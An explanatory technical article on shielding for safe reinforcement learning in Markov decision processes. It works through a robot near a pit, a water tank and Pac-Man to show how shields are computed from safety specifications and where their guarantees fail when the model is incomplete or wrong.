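# Safe reinforcement learning with shields in Markov decision processes: safety specifications, safety-relevant fragments and the limits of the guarantee

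## Markov decision processes, safety specifications and shields

Shielding is a technique for keeping a reinforcement-learning agent from taking dangerous actions. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield is a separate component that checks the agent's options against a formal model of the environment and blocks or replaces those that are too dangerous according to the model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to learning agents, taking it from work on reactive systems, which are programs, such as controllers, that respond continually to their surroundings. Shielding still has few applications, which *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mainly to a lack of software connecting the construction of shields with the standard tools for training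 agents.

### A robot near a pit

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to each next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, illustrate the definition with a robot on a small grid that has one hazardous square. In an even smaller example, with four states, a robot carries a parcel from a depot to a customer. The direct route runs along a ledge above a pit. A detour avoids the ledge but is poorly marked, so the robot strays onto the ledge one time in five.

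| State | Action | Next states and their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | direct | ledge 1 |
| Depot | detour | customer 0.8, ledge 0.2 |
| Ledge | fast | customer 0.8, pit 0.2 |
| Ledge | slow | customer 0.45, ledge 0.5, pit 0.05 |

A run ends at the customer or in the pit. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each step. Suppose a delivery adds 10 points, the detour subtracts 6 and each slow step subtracts 2. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the aim of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Going direct and fast earns 8 points on average, direct and slow 5, and the detour 3.6 or 3, depending on how the robot crosses the ledge if it strays there. Going direct and fast is therefore the best policy, even though the robot falls into the pit on one run in five.

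The agent does not start with the table, so it has to explore, which means trying actions out, including some that look poor so far. If it tries the fast crossing a hundred times, it will fall about twenty times, and without those falls it has no evidence that the crossing is dangerous. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent that has stopped exploring and only uses what it has learned is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

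### From a rule to a set of bad states

A shield needs an exact statement of what must not happen. Most work on shields covers only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every infinite run that breaks it has a finite beginning (a "bad prefix") after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. "The robot never falls into the pit" is a safety property. "The robot eventually reaches the customer" is not, because a robot that has not yet reached the customer may still do so later. Adding a deadline of 30 minutes makes it a safety property, because any violation is certain once the 30 minutes have passed.

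Linear temporal logic, the usual language for these rules, adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (¬):

- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

The sentence "the robot never falls into the pit" becomes G ¬pit, and "whenever the alarm sounds, the robot stands still one step later" becomes G(alarm → X still). "The robot keeps off the ledge until someone has inspected its brakes" becomes (¬ledge U inspected) ∨ G ¬ledge, where ∨ means "or". The second part is needed because ¬ledge U inspected alone also requires an inspection to take place at some point. A robot that always kept off the ledge and never had its brakes inspected would violate that shorter formula while obeying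 the sentence, and no finite run would reveal the violation.

Checking G ¬pit requires only the robot's current position. The brake rule also depends on the robot's history, since standing on the ledge is harmless after an inspection and a violation before one. A small automaton can track this history. It starts in the state "waiting", moves to "cleared" when an inspection occurs, and moves to "broken" if the robot reaches the ledge first. It never leaves "cleared" or "broken". Pairing each state of the MDP with each state of the automaton gives a larger MDP, called the product. If the robot's map has five places (the four above and an inspection bay), the product has at most 15 states. The pair (ledge, cleared) is harmless, and every pair that contains "broken" is bad.

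In the product, the agent breaks the rule exactly when it reaches a bad state. Such an automaton exists for every safety property that linear temporal logic can express, and Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) prove in *RECREG* that the probability of obeying the rule equals one minus the probability of reaching a bad state of the product. Shielding can therefore be defined in terms of bad states without loss of generality. The agent needs to see the automaton's state as well as its own position, because the right action at a given position may depend on the automaton's state.

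### The minimal probability of a violation

Under an absolute specification, no run may ever reach a bad state. Whether this can be met depends only on the transition graph, which records which transitions are possible, and not on their exact probabilities. The robot cannot meet such a specification because both actions at the depot may lead to the ledge, and both actions on the ledge may lead to the pit. Where no action is safe in this strict sense, no absolute shield exists, and Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the requirement if the application permits it.

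A probabilistic specification instead requires that the probability of reaching a bad state from the initial state not exceed a safety threshold. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) denotes this threshold by ν. For the robot, let ν be 0.05.

Whether any policy can stay below the threshold is a matter for model checking, that is, for computing from a model whether, or with what probability, a specification holds. Write m(s) for the lowest probability of ever falling into the pit that any policy can achieve from state s. In the pit this probability is 1, and at the customer it is 0. Everywhere else the agent picks the action with the smallest risk, and the risk of an action is the average of the risks of the states to which it leads:

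m(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′.

On the ledge, the fast crossing has a risk of 0.2. The slow one has a risk of 0.05 in the present step, plus a 0.5 chance of remaining on the ledge and facing the same choice. If slow is the better action, then m(ledge) = 0.05 + 0.5 · m(ledge), which gives m(ledge) = 0.1. This is below 0.2, so slow is better. From the depot, the direct way has the whole risk of the ledge, 0.1, and the detour has a fifth of it, 0.02. So m(depot) = 0.02, and at least one policy satisfies the specification. The same calculation with the maximum in place of the minimum gives 0.2 for the riskiest policy. A shield is useful when, as here, some policies satisfy the specification and others do not.

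Larger models have to be solved by computer, most commonly with value iteration. This method starts from a risk of 1 in the pit and 0 everywhere else, and applies the equation repeatedly. For the ledge it yields 0.05, then 0.075, then 0.0875, approaching 0.1. After h rounds, the value is exactly the minimal probability of falling within h steps, where h is called the horizon. A finite horizon often makes more sense than an unlimited one, since small risks accumulate if a system runs for long enough. A robot that falls on 2% of its deliveries has an 87% chance of at least one fall in a hundred deliveries. Könighofer and colleagues suggest using the length of the mission or the expected battery life as the horizon.

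### What a shield does with these numbers

In the most general definition, from Heck and colleagues, a shield is a function that takes the history so far and the agent's proposed choice, which may be a random mixture of actions, and returns the choice that the environment receives. The function does not take the agent's policy as an input, so the same shield works for any agent.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. This is easy to set up with several common learning algorithms, which have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, but it can be difficult with others. A post-shield lets acceptable choices through and replaces the rest, and it works even with an agent whose policy is fixed. If the agent is still training, the designer must decide what it should learn from an action that it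 proposed but did not carry out. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalizing the blocked action or assigning it the reward that its replacement earned. Under either scheme, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The two types of shield are otherwise nearly interchangeable. Listing the actions that a post-shield would allow turns it into a pre-shield, and adding a rule for choosing replacements turns a pre-shield into a post-shield.

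Suppose the robot's shield allows an action if the minimal risk after it is at most 0.05. At the depot it blocks the direct way and allows the detour. On the ledge both actions exceed the limit, so the shield needs a fallback, and the natural one is to allow only the safest action, the slow crossing. With this shield the robot falls on 2% of its runs, even on the first day of training, when the agent knows nothing about the pit. The average reward is 3 points, against 8 for the unshielded optimum. Part of that loss is unnecessary. If the robot took the detour and crossed fast whenever it strayed, it would fall on 4% of runs, which is within the limit, and earn 3.6 points, but the shield blocks the fast crossing. A shield is permissive if it blocks few safe policies, and this one could be more permissive.

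Könighofer and colleagues tested pre-shields on a simulated delivery drone in two grid worlds. In the first, the shield was computed as if a second drone were trying to cause a collision. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never violated the specification and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually reached a similar reward after many collisions. In the second, each cell had a wind with a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course, and the shields limited the risk over 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Stricter limits led to fewer violations. The agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 also learned faster and reached higher rewards than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a limit of 0, which had to fly all the way round a building. These conditions were favourable because the simulated worlds satisfied the assumptions used to build the shields.

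The more common ways of making an agent safer change what it learns. One method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation, but the penalty's weight is hard to choose. For the robot, the direct, fast route is still the best policy at a penalty of 25 points per fall, while at 31 points the detour with a slow crossing is best. In experiments with a learned model, *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that too low a weight often left violations in place and too high a weight often kept the agent from learning the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) likewise reports fewer violations but slower learning as the penalty grows. Another method assigns a cost to violations and limits the expected total. That limit applies to an average, and an agent may exceed it many times while still learning to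 respect it, as *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) notes. A shield acts before the violation, but it needs a model that someone has to supply.

That model can be much smaller than the full MDP, which models everything that affects the agent's reward or safety. If the robot has 50 battery levels and 20 possible customers, its full MDP has 4,000 states, but four states are enough to compute the risks if neither feature affects the chance of a fall. This reduced MDP is called the safety-relevant fragment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) uses it to make model checking feasible in environments whose full MDP is far too large.

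The condition about the battery is easy to get wrong. Suppose that a low battery weakens the brakes, that the slow crossing depends on the brakes, and that each slow step then ends in the pit with probability 0.15 instead of 0.05. The true risk of crossing slowly is now 0.3, while the fast crossing still has a risk of 0.2. Because the shield's model does not include the battery, the shield still forces the robot to cross slowly, even though this is now the more dangerous choice. The 2% is still provably correct for the four-state model. Alshiekh and colleagues include the same limit in their proof of correctness, which covers only environments that behave as the model allows. The following cases examine what a shield's guarantee implies about the world when the model is incomplete, estimated from data or wrong.

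## A water tank: shielding when every hazard can be avoided

The robot near the pit cannot meet an absolute specification, because every route to the customer carries some risk of a fall. A controller can meet one in Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres enter the tank each second while the inflow valve is open, and none enter while it is shut. In either case, up to 1 litre leaves each second. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy consumption depends on the water level in a way the designers do not know. The agent opens and shuts the valve and has to learn by trial which levels require little energy.

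The tank must never overflow or run dry. After every switch, the valve must also keep its new setting for at least three seconds, which limits wear. With one step per second, the specification has these parts, all of which must hold (∧ means "and"):

- G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
- G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

According to the second line, a valve that is open now and shut one second from now must still be shut two and three seconds from now. The third line is the same rule for opening.

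The flow ranges make this specification achievable. An open valve lets in at least 1 litre per second, which is the maximum outflow, so the level cannot fall while the valve is open. The level also cannot rise while the valve is shut. Near either limit, one of the two settings is therefore safe. But the valve rule may keep the controller from choosing that setting for another two seconds, so the controller has to plan ahead.

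### Shields for hardware designs

Shields of this kind were originally meant for hardware that is too complex to verify in full. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) give the example of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. Three safety rules apply: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a phase in which both are red. The controller may also handle car sensors, pedestrian buttons and other crossings, and it may contain a bug that testing easily misses, such as a direct switch of green between the roads that happens only if the last car leaves the farm road at one particular moment. However complex the controller is, the shield simply reads its signals and changes them only when they would break one of the three rules.

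At the crossing, the shield can correct a wrong signal at the moment the controller sends it. For some rules, a correction may come too late if the shield waits until the next state is a forbidden one. Bloem and colleagues therefore have the shield step in as soon as the design leaves the set of states from which the rules can still be enforced. The tank's shield must also act early, and it needs a model of how the water behaves.

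### From the rules to a game

An automaton keeps track of the rules. It has an error state and six other states, which record whether the valve is open or shut and whether it has been so for one second, two, or three or more. Switching the valve before the third second leads to the error state, as does a water level below 1 or above 99.

The model of the water is called the abstraction. It divides the level into 100 bands of one litre, so a reading of 93 means at least 93 litres but less than 94. Each second, the reading may rise by 0, 1 or 2 if the valve is open, and may stay the same or fall by 1 if it is shut. The abstraction contains no probabilities and nothing about energy. It must be conservative, meaning it includes everything the real tank can do, though it may also include behaviour that never occurs.

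Pairing the six automaton states with the 100 bands gives 600 states. An error state and one special state, discussed later with the stronger pump, bring the total to the 602 that Alshiekh and colleagues report. The agent plays a game on these states against an imaginary opponent called the environment. Each second, the agent sets the valve and the environment picks any change in the reading that the abstraction permits. The agent loses if the game ever reaches the error state. A strategy that wins even when the environment tries to make the agent lose will work for every possible sequence of flows.

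Könighofer and colleagues describe an algorithm that solves the game by working backwards from the error state. It marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does, the environment can move the game into the error state or a state already marked as dangerous. The algorithm stops when there are no more states to mark, and its running time grows linearly with the size of the game.

For the tank, the calculation takes two rounds by hand. The first round marks a reading of 98 with the valve open for one second as dangerous, because the valve must stay open and the reading may then be 100. The second marks a reading of 96 with the same valve state, because the reading may be 98 a second later with the valve still locked open. Nine of the 594 states with a reading from 1 to 99 are dangerous. The rest form the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid the error state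 forever.

The shield allows an action if every state that may follow it lies in the winning region. The next table shows the results of this test for a few states in which the valve has kept its setting for at least three seconds, so the agent is free to switch it.

| Reading | Valve | Worst case | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | open | shutting: 3, 2, 1, 0 | stay open |
| 4 | open | shutting: 4, 3, 2, 1 | stay open or shut |
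| 93 | shut | opening: 93, 95, 97, 99 | stay shut or open |
| 94 | shut | opening: 94, 96, 98, 100 | stay shut |
| 94 | open | staying open: 96, then shutting is still possible | stay open or shut |

These results agree with the paper's two thresholds. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, and when the tank is nearly empty, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. At a reading of 94, a valve that has been open for three seconds may stay open because the agent can shut it at any time, but a shut valve must stay shut because opening it would lock it open for three seconds.

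### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of a shield built this way. The first is correctness, meaning that as long as the environment stays within the abstraction, every run satisfies the specification and the shield always leaves the agent at least one action.

The shield can guarantee safety by checking only one step ahead. From any state in the winning region, at least one action keeps the tank in the region whatever the environment does. If the tank starts in the region and the shield allows only such actions, the tank never leaves it. The shield does not need to keep a record of how close the agent has come to a limit. This argument requires the permitted risk to be exactly zero, and a later example with five states shows how it fails when each step may carry a small risk.

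The second property is minimal interference, which means the shield blocks an action only when necessary. Suppose it blocks opening the valve at 94 litres. The proof constructs an MDP that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which every change the abstraction permits has a positive probability. If the reading rises by 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, opening the valve at 94 leads to an overflow within three seconds with probability 1/27, and the agent cannot remove this risk afterwards without breaking the valve rule. A shield that allowed this action could therefore not be correct for every tank that fits the abstraction.

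Minimal interference is therefore also relative to the abstraction. If the real pump never delivers more than 1.5 litres per second, opening at 94 brings the level to 98.5 at most, which is safe, but the shield still blocks it. The shield is minimal in the sense of the proof because its model allows a stronger inflow.

### Learning under the shield

A shield changes what happens when the agent acts, so it is not obvious that the agent can still learn a good policy. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that it can, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. Any algorithm with a proof of convergence for ordinary MDPs then converges here as well. The argument has two conditions:

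- The shield's corrections must not change over time. If it chooses replacements at random, the probabilities may depend on the current state and on the agent's proposal, but they have to stay fixed.
- The agent must observe the state of the shield. At 50 litres, a proposal to shut the valve takes effect if the valve has been open for three seconds and has no effect if it has been open for one. An agent that observed only the level would find that the same action in the same state has different results for no apparent reason.

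The agent does not need the shield's state if the environment's state determines it. This would be true of the tank if there were no valve rule.

A shield that blocks too much can rule out the best safe policy, so an agent may converge to a worse one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions that prevent this loss for safety filters, which resemble shields but work on the original environment instead of a finite abstraction. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever. An agent that learns the optimal policy under such a filter, and keeps the filter afterwards, does as well in the long run as the best policy that never violates safety. The theorem requires the agent to start in the safe set, rewards to be bounded, and the environment,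 the rewards and the filter to stay the same over time. The tank's shield is perfect only if the real tank can do everything that the abstraction permits. With the weaker pump, the agent may learn a somewhat worse policy than safety requires.

In practice a perfect filter is hard to obtain. Oh and colleagues tested two approximations with a simulated car on two tasks, with five random seeds each. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop. It allowed no violations on either task. The other filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two comparison methods that had no filter. Agents trained under either filter reached rewards at least as high as those of the comparison methods.

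The tank also shows why a post-shield has to stay in place after training. If the agent proposes to open the shut valve at 94 litres, the shield keeps it shut. If the proposed action receives the reward of the action that replaced it, "open" and "stay shut" end up with the same estimated value, because both have the same effect. An agent that breaks ties at random will then keep proposing to open the valve half of the time. This is harmless under the shield, but without the shield the tank can overflow within three seconds. The agent has also never experienced an overflow, so it has no data from which to learn to avoid one.

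Penalizing replaced proposals does not reliably prevent this and may also hinder learning. Alshiekh and colleagues tested agents with and without a penalty in a grid world with a moving obstacle. Some agents proposed one action, while others proposed a ranked list of three, from which the shield took the first safe one. Only the agent with the ranked list and no penalty found the optimal path. Könighofer and colleagues likewise recommend tying the reward to the action the shield carries out.

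Even if the shield will stay on, it matters when the designers introduce it, because an agent that trains without a shield can come to rely on actions that the shield later blocks. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), which covers systems such as a bouncing ball and an oil pump, reports that agents trained under a shield outperformed agents that received one only after training.

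### Experiments

The tank's shield took less than a second to compute. The shields for two grid worlds took less than 2 seconds each, one for a simulated car took 2 seconds, and one for a small version of Pac-Man, on an 18 × 5 grid, took less than 7 seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues trained agents for the tank with two standard algorithms over 1,000 episodes. Both algorithms found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but much sooner with it.

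In the car experiment, the agent learned to drive clockwise around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing into walls when training ended after about 150 episodes, whereas the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. The shielded Pac-Man agent cleared the maze from the first episode onwards. In the smaller grid world, the shielded agent reached the highest reward, but an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never did. Shielding does not always speed up learning, however. In the 2017 version of the paper, a shield for the Atari game Seaquest prevented all violations but did not affect the agent's performance.

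All these environments were simulations, and the grid-world shields used an exact model of the grid. The experiments therefore test learning only with a correct abstraction. The tank is simple enough that the effects of a wrong abstraction can be calculated by hand. The calculations below are not from the paper.

### A stronger pump

Suppose a new pump delivers up to 2.4 litres per second and nobody updates the abstraction, where the limit is still 2. The tank holds 93 litres, the valve has been shut for a while, and no water is flowing out. The shield allows the agent to open the valve. If the pump runs at full strength, the level is 95.4 litres after one second, 97.8 after two and 100.2 after three, by which time the tank has overflowed.

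The readings before the overflow were 93, 95 and 97, all possible under the abstraction, so the overflow itself is the first observation that contradicts the model. Even an operator who noticed the fast rise after one second could not have shut the valve without breaking the valve rule. The error could also go unnoticed for a long time, because from 93 litres the tank overflows only if the pump is near full strength and at most 0.2 litres flow out during the three seconds, so many months without an accident would be weak evidence that the abstraction is correct.

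With a pump that delivers 3 litres per second, the contradiction appears earlier, because the reading jumps from 93 to 96 in the first second, which the abstraction excludes. The game then enters the special state mentioned above, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the paradise state, and the agent wins whatever it does from then on. This makes sense when solving the game, since the shield has to work only in environments that fit the abstraction. But a shield that follows the construction literally will then allow every action, even though the water has just turned out to be more dangerous than in the model. A designer can instead attach an alarm or an emergency routine to this state. The later cruise control case covers how to detect such departures from the abstraction.

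A wider range in the abstraction would have prevented the accident. If the model allows for an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, the reading can rise by 9 in three seconds. The highest reading at which the valve may open then drops from 93 to 90, with little loss to the agent.

But widening a range does not always work. If the outflow can reach 1.1 litres per second instead of 1 and the inflow is at its minimum, the level falls by 0.1 litres per second even with the valve open, and a tank with 93 litres runs dry in about 15 minutes. A correct abstraction would have to include this possibility, so no state would be safe and no absolute shield would exist. With the old abstraction, a shield can still be computed and proved correct, but the tank can run dry even if the shield makes no avoidable mistake.

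### A missing rule

A shield can also fail to protect the tank even when the model of the water is perfect. Suppose the designers forget the valve rule and write down only the first line of the specification. The same computation then produces a more permissive shield. It lets the agent open the valve at any reading up to 97 and shut it at any reading down to 2, because the agent can reverse each decision a second later.

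In between, the agent may switch the valve every second, or 3,600 times an hour. With the rule, it could switch at most 1,200 times an hour. The reward may even encourage frequent switching. If the heater is most efficient at about 40 litres, inflow averages 1.5 litres per second while the valve is open, and outflow averages 0.5, the agent can hold the level steady by opening the valve for one second in every three. This saves energy but wears out the valve, because it takes two switches every three seconds, or 2,400 an hour.

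Both proofs still hold for this shield. It is correct, because the tank never overflows or runs dry, and it interferes minimally, because the specification as written does not require blocking a switch that only causes wear. An agent that maximizes its reward will take any permitted action that increases it, so a forgotten rule may matter more for a learning agent than for a controller that an engineer designed with the valve in mind.

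### Possible transitions and their probabilities

Constructing the tank's shield required no probabilities. The thresholds of 4 and 93 are the same whether the inflow reaches 2 litres per second very often or only once in a million seconds, because two MDPs with the same transition graph have the same winning region. The designers need no data on how often people draw hot water, and a wrong estimate would do no harm unless it led them to treat a possible transition as impossible.

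If the transition graph includes a transition that never occurs, the shield may be stricter than necessary or no shield may exist, but an existing shield does not become unsafe. The guarantee can fail, however, if the graph leaves out even one transition that does occur. For example, if a cracked pipe lets 2 litres escape per second, the shield still allows the agent to shut the valve at 4 litres, and the tank may be dry after two seconds.

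The software described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* avoids such omissions in simulated environments by generating the model automatically from the simulated grid world. It computes the shield once, before training starts, and users do not have to write or look at the model. For a real tank, there is no such source for a complete list of what can happen, so an engineer has to decide which failures to include.

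Including every possible fault in the abstraction does not work either. For example, a valve may get stuck open. If the abstraction allows this at every step, the environment can keep the valve open until the tank overflows, whatever the agent does. Every state is then dangerous and no absolute shield exists, even if the valve sticks only once in ten years. If the abstraction leaves the fault out, a shield exists again, but its guarantee covers only tanks whose valves never stick. Könighofer and colleagues make the same point about sensors and actuators in general. For such cases they recommend a probabilistic model, in which a fault is possible but rare and the shield keeps the risk low instead of ruling it out.

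## Pac-Man and a warehouse: checking safety on a small part of the model

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, collects dots and tries to avoid ghosts. An absolute shield was enough for the small maze that Alshiekh and colleagues used, but in the classic maze no strategy rules out capture. A shield for that maze has to compare probabilities of capture, so it needs a model of how the ghosts move. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues built such shields for Pac-Man and for a fork-lift truck in a warehouse. They computed the risks on the safety-relevant fragment, a small part of the full MDP, and left collecting points to reinforcement learning.

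### From the maze to the fragment

The maze becomes a graph. Each node is a place where Pac-Man or a ghost can be, and each edge is a possible move to a neighbouring place. Pac-Man and the ghosts take turns, so a state of the fragment consists of the positions of Pac-Man and each ghost, and whose turn it is. On Pac-Man's turn, the agent chooses an edge. On a ghost's turn, the ghost moves along an edge picked at random, and these random moves are the only source of chance in the fragment.

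To estimate the probabilities of the ghosts' moves, Jansen and colleagues observed each ghost in small mazes and counted what it did. Separate counts for every position of Pac-Man would have required a lot of data. They therefore divided the maze into zones as seen from the ghost, such as near or far and north or south, and assumed that a ghost behaves the same way wherever Pac-Man is within a zone. If h(e, c) is the number of times the ghost took edge e while Pac-Man was in zone c, the estimated probability of that move is

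B(e | c) = h(e, c) / Σ h(e′, c), where the sum runs over all edges e′ that leave the ghost's present node.

Suppose that in 200 observations at a crossing, with Pac-Man near and to the north, the ghost went north 140 times, east 40 times and west 20 times. The model then gives these moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Because the zones are relative to the ghost, the model can use the same estimates in larger mazes where nobody has observed the ghost.

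The model checker treats these estimates as exact, but they are not. If the ghost never went south in the 200 observations, the model gives that move a probability of zero and the transition graph omits it, even though it may well occur. A move with a true probability of 1% has a 13% chance of not appearing in 200 observations. More data reduces this problem, and a later case covers shields that allow for it. But more data does not help if the ghost's behaviour depends on something that the zones do not distinguish.

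The fragment leaves out the dots. Eating them earns points, but in this model the dots don't affect where Pac-Man can go or how the ghosts move, so they don't change the probability of capture. If the ghosts moved faster when few dots were left, the fragment would have to include at least the number of dots left.

Leaving out the dots makes the model far smaller. Each dot is either present or gone, so n dots multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ. A small maze with 20 places, one ghost and 15 dots has 800 states without the dots and about 26 million with them. For the classic maze, Jansen and colleagues give about 10¹² states for the fragment and 10⁵⁰ for the full MDP. About 126 dots would produce this difference, a factor of 10³⁸.

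Even 10¹² states were too many to analyse at once on the desktop computer used for the experiments. Jansen and colleagues instead took each state in which Pac-Man has to choose and separately computed the lowest probability of capture within the next ten steps. Each computation needs only the states reachable within those ten steps, which left MDPs of roughly a million states each. It can also ignore any ghost more than 20 moves away, because the ghost and Pac-Man could not meet within ten steps even if they headed straight for each other. The largest maze, with 27 × 25 cells and four ghosts, needed 269,426 runs of the model checker and about five and a half hours on a single processor.

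Besides saving time, the short horizon addressed two problems. Over an unlimited horizon, the probability of a violation was often 1 whatever the agent did, so a shield could not use it to choose between actions. Errors in the estimated ghost behaviour also accumulate over longer horizons. However, the computed risks cover only the next ten steps.

### The rule for allowing an action

For each action a, the model checker computes a risk v(a). This is the lowest probability of a violation within the horizon if the agent takes a now and makes the safest choices afterwards. Let v* be the risk of the safest action in the same state. A δ-shield, with δ between 0 and 1, allows action a if

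δ · v(a) ≤ v*.

Suppose Pac-Man is at a crossing where going left has a risk of 0.02, going straight 0.03 and going right 0.15. Going left is safest, so v* = 0.02.

| Action | Risk | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.02 | 0.01 ≤ 0.02, allowed | 0.002 ≤ 0.02, allowed |
| Straight | 0.03 | 0.015 ≤ 0.02, allowed | 0.003 ≤ 0.02, allowed |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.075 > 0.02, blocked | 0.015 ≤ 0.02, allowed |

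With δ = 0.5 the shield allows actions with up to twice the risk of the safest action, and with δ = 0.1 up to ten times. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest action, which is moving left in this example, or several actions if they tie for safest. With δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

The shield always allows the safest action in each state, because δ is at most 1 and so δ · v* can never exceed v*. It therefore needs no fallback, unlike the robot's shield with its fixed limit of 0.05. Because the safest action stays available everywhere, blocking other actions does not change the minimal risk of any state. The shield can therefore be computed one state at a time, since the result for one crossing does not depend on which actions are blocked at another.

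Oddly, the rule is strictest where Pac-Man has a perfectly safe option and most lenient where every option is dangerous. If going left carries no risk, then v* = 0 and the condition becomes δ · v(a) ≤ 0. For any positive δ, only actions with zero risk satisfy it, so even a shield with δ = 0.001 would block an action with a risk of one in a million. But in a state where the safest action has a risk of 0.5, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows an action that leads to certain capture.

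*Shielded Decision-Making in MDPs* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, avoided the strictness at zero by comparing probabilities of survival instead of capture. It allowed an action if its probability of survival was at least δ times the best one available. If going left carries no risk and δ is 0.9, an action needs at least a 0.9 chance of survival, so the rule allows going straight (0.97) but blocks going right (0.85). The 2020 rule would block both at the same δ, so a value of δ can be interpreted only alongside the rule that uses it.

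A strict shield can also keep the agent from finishing its task. Pac-Man might stay in a safe corner forever because all the remaining dots are near ghosts. In their experiments, Jansen and colleagues dealt with this by lowering δ when the agent stopped making progress and raising it again afterwards. Under the 2020 rule, this has no effect in a state with a risk-free action unless δ drops to zero. The 2018 version also proposed a more direct remedy, in which the shield must allow at least one of the blocked actions that would have led to progress, chosen to depart as little as possible from the δ rule.

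The rule does not limit the total risk over a game. Each v(a) assumes that the agent makes the safest choices afterwards, but the agent may take a slightly risky action at every crossing, and these risks add up, as the next case shows. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may still lead to a violation with high probability, and Heck and colleagues find that δ-shields guarantee no bound on that probability. A stricter alternative in the 2020 paper allows an action only if its risk is below a fixed limit even when the worst choices follow. That limit would hold from then on whatever the agent did, but some states might have no allowed action, and in others the shield might be too restrictive for the agent to achieve much.

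### Results in the maze

The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action. It calculated these values from three hand-made features, rather than estimating them separately for each state: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. It chose 5% of its moves at random. The agent gained 10 points for each dot and lost 1 for each step. An episode ended with a 500-point bonus when Pac-Man had collected all the dots, or with a 500-point penalty when a ghost caught it.

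The following results are averages over the 300 episodes of training.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The table does not list violations, but the share of episodes that contain one can be calculated from the win rate, because every episode ends either with an empty maze or with a capture, which is a violation. With the shield, the share of episodes that ended in capture fell from 96% to 16% with one ghost, but only from 99% to 93% with three. With four ghosts, practically every episode ended in capture, with or without the shield.

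The score can rise even if the number of captures does not fall. In the largest maze, the average score rose by 469 points while the win rate stayed at zero. Since Pac-Man loses 500 points when captured and needs at least one step to collect each dot, the shielded Pac-Man must have collected at least 93 dots per episode on average to reach its score of 339.9, compared with at least 41 for the unshielded one. The shield probably delayed capture long enough for Pac-Man to collect more dots, which is useful in a game but much less useful where a single collision is unacceptable.

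The win rate is also incomplete, because it counts a capture after 20 steps the same as one after 500. If shielded episodes lasted longer, the number of captures per step may have fallen considerably even with four ghosts, but neither the scores nor the win rates show by how much. They also do not show why the remaining captures happened. When the shielded Pac-Man lost to a single ghost, the shield may have permitted the risk, the danger may have been more than ten steps away, or the ghost model may have underestimated the probability of the ghost's move.

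The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain. For a 9 × 7 maze with one ghost, Jansen and colleagues reported training win rates of 0.08 without a shield and 0.52 with one in 2018, and 0.04 and 0.84 two years later. Both tables show a large benefit, but they give averages without any measure of spread, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is chance. In 2018 they also tested the agents after training, in ten games each. In this maze the shielded agent won eight games and the unshielded agent won one. With three ghosts the shielded agent won one game, and with four it won none.

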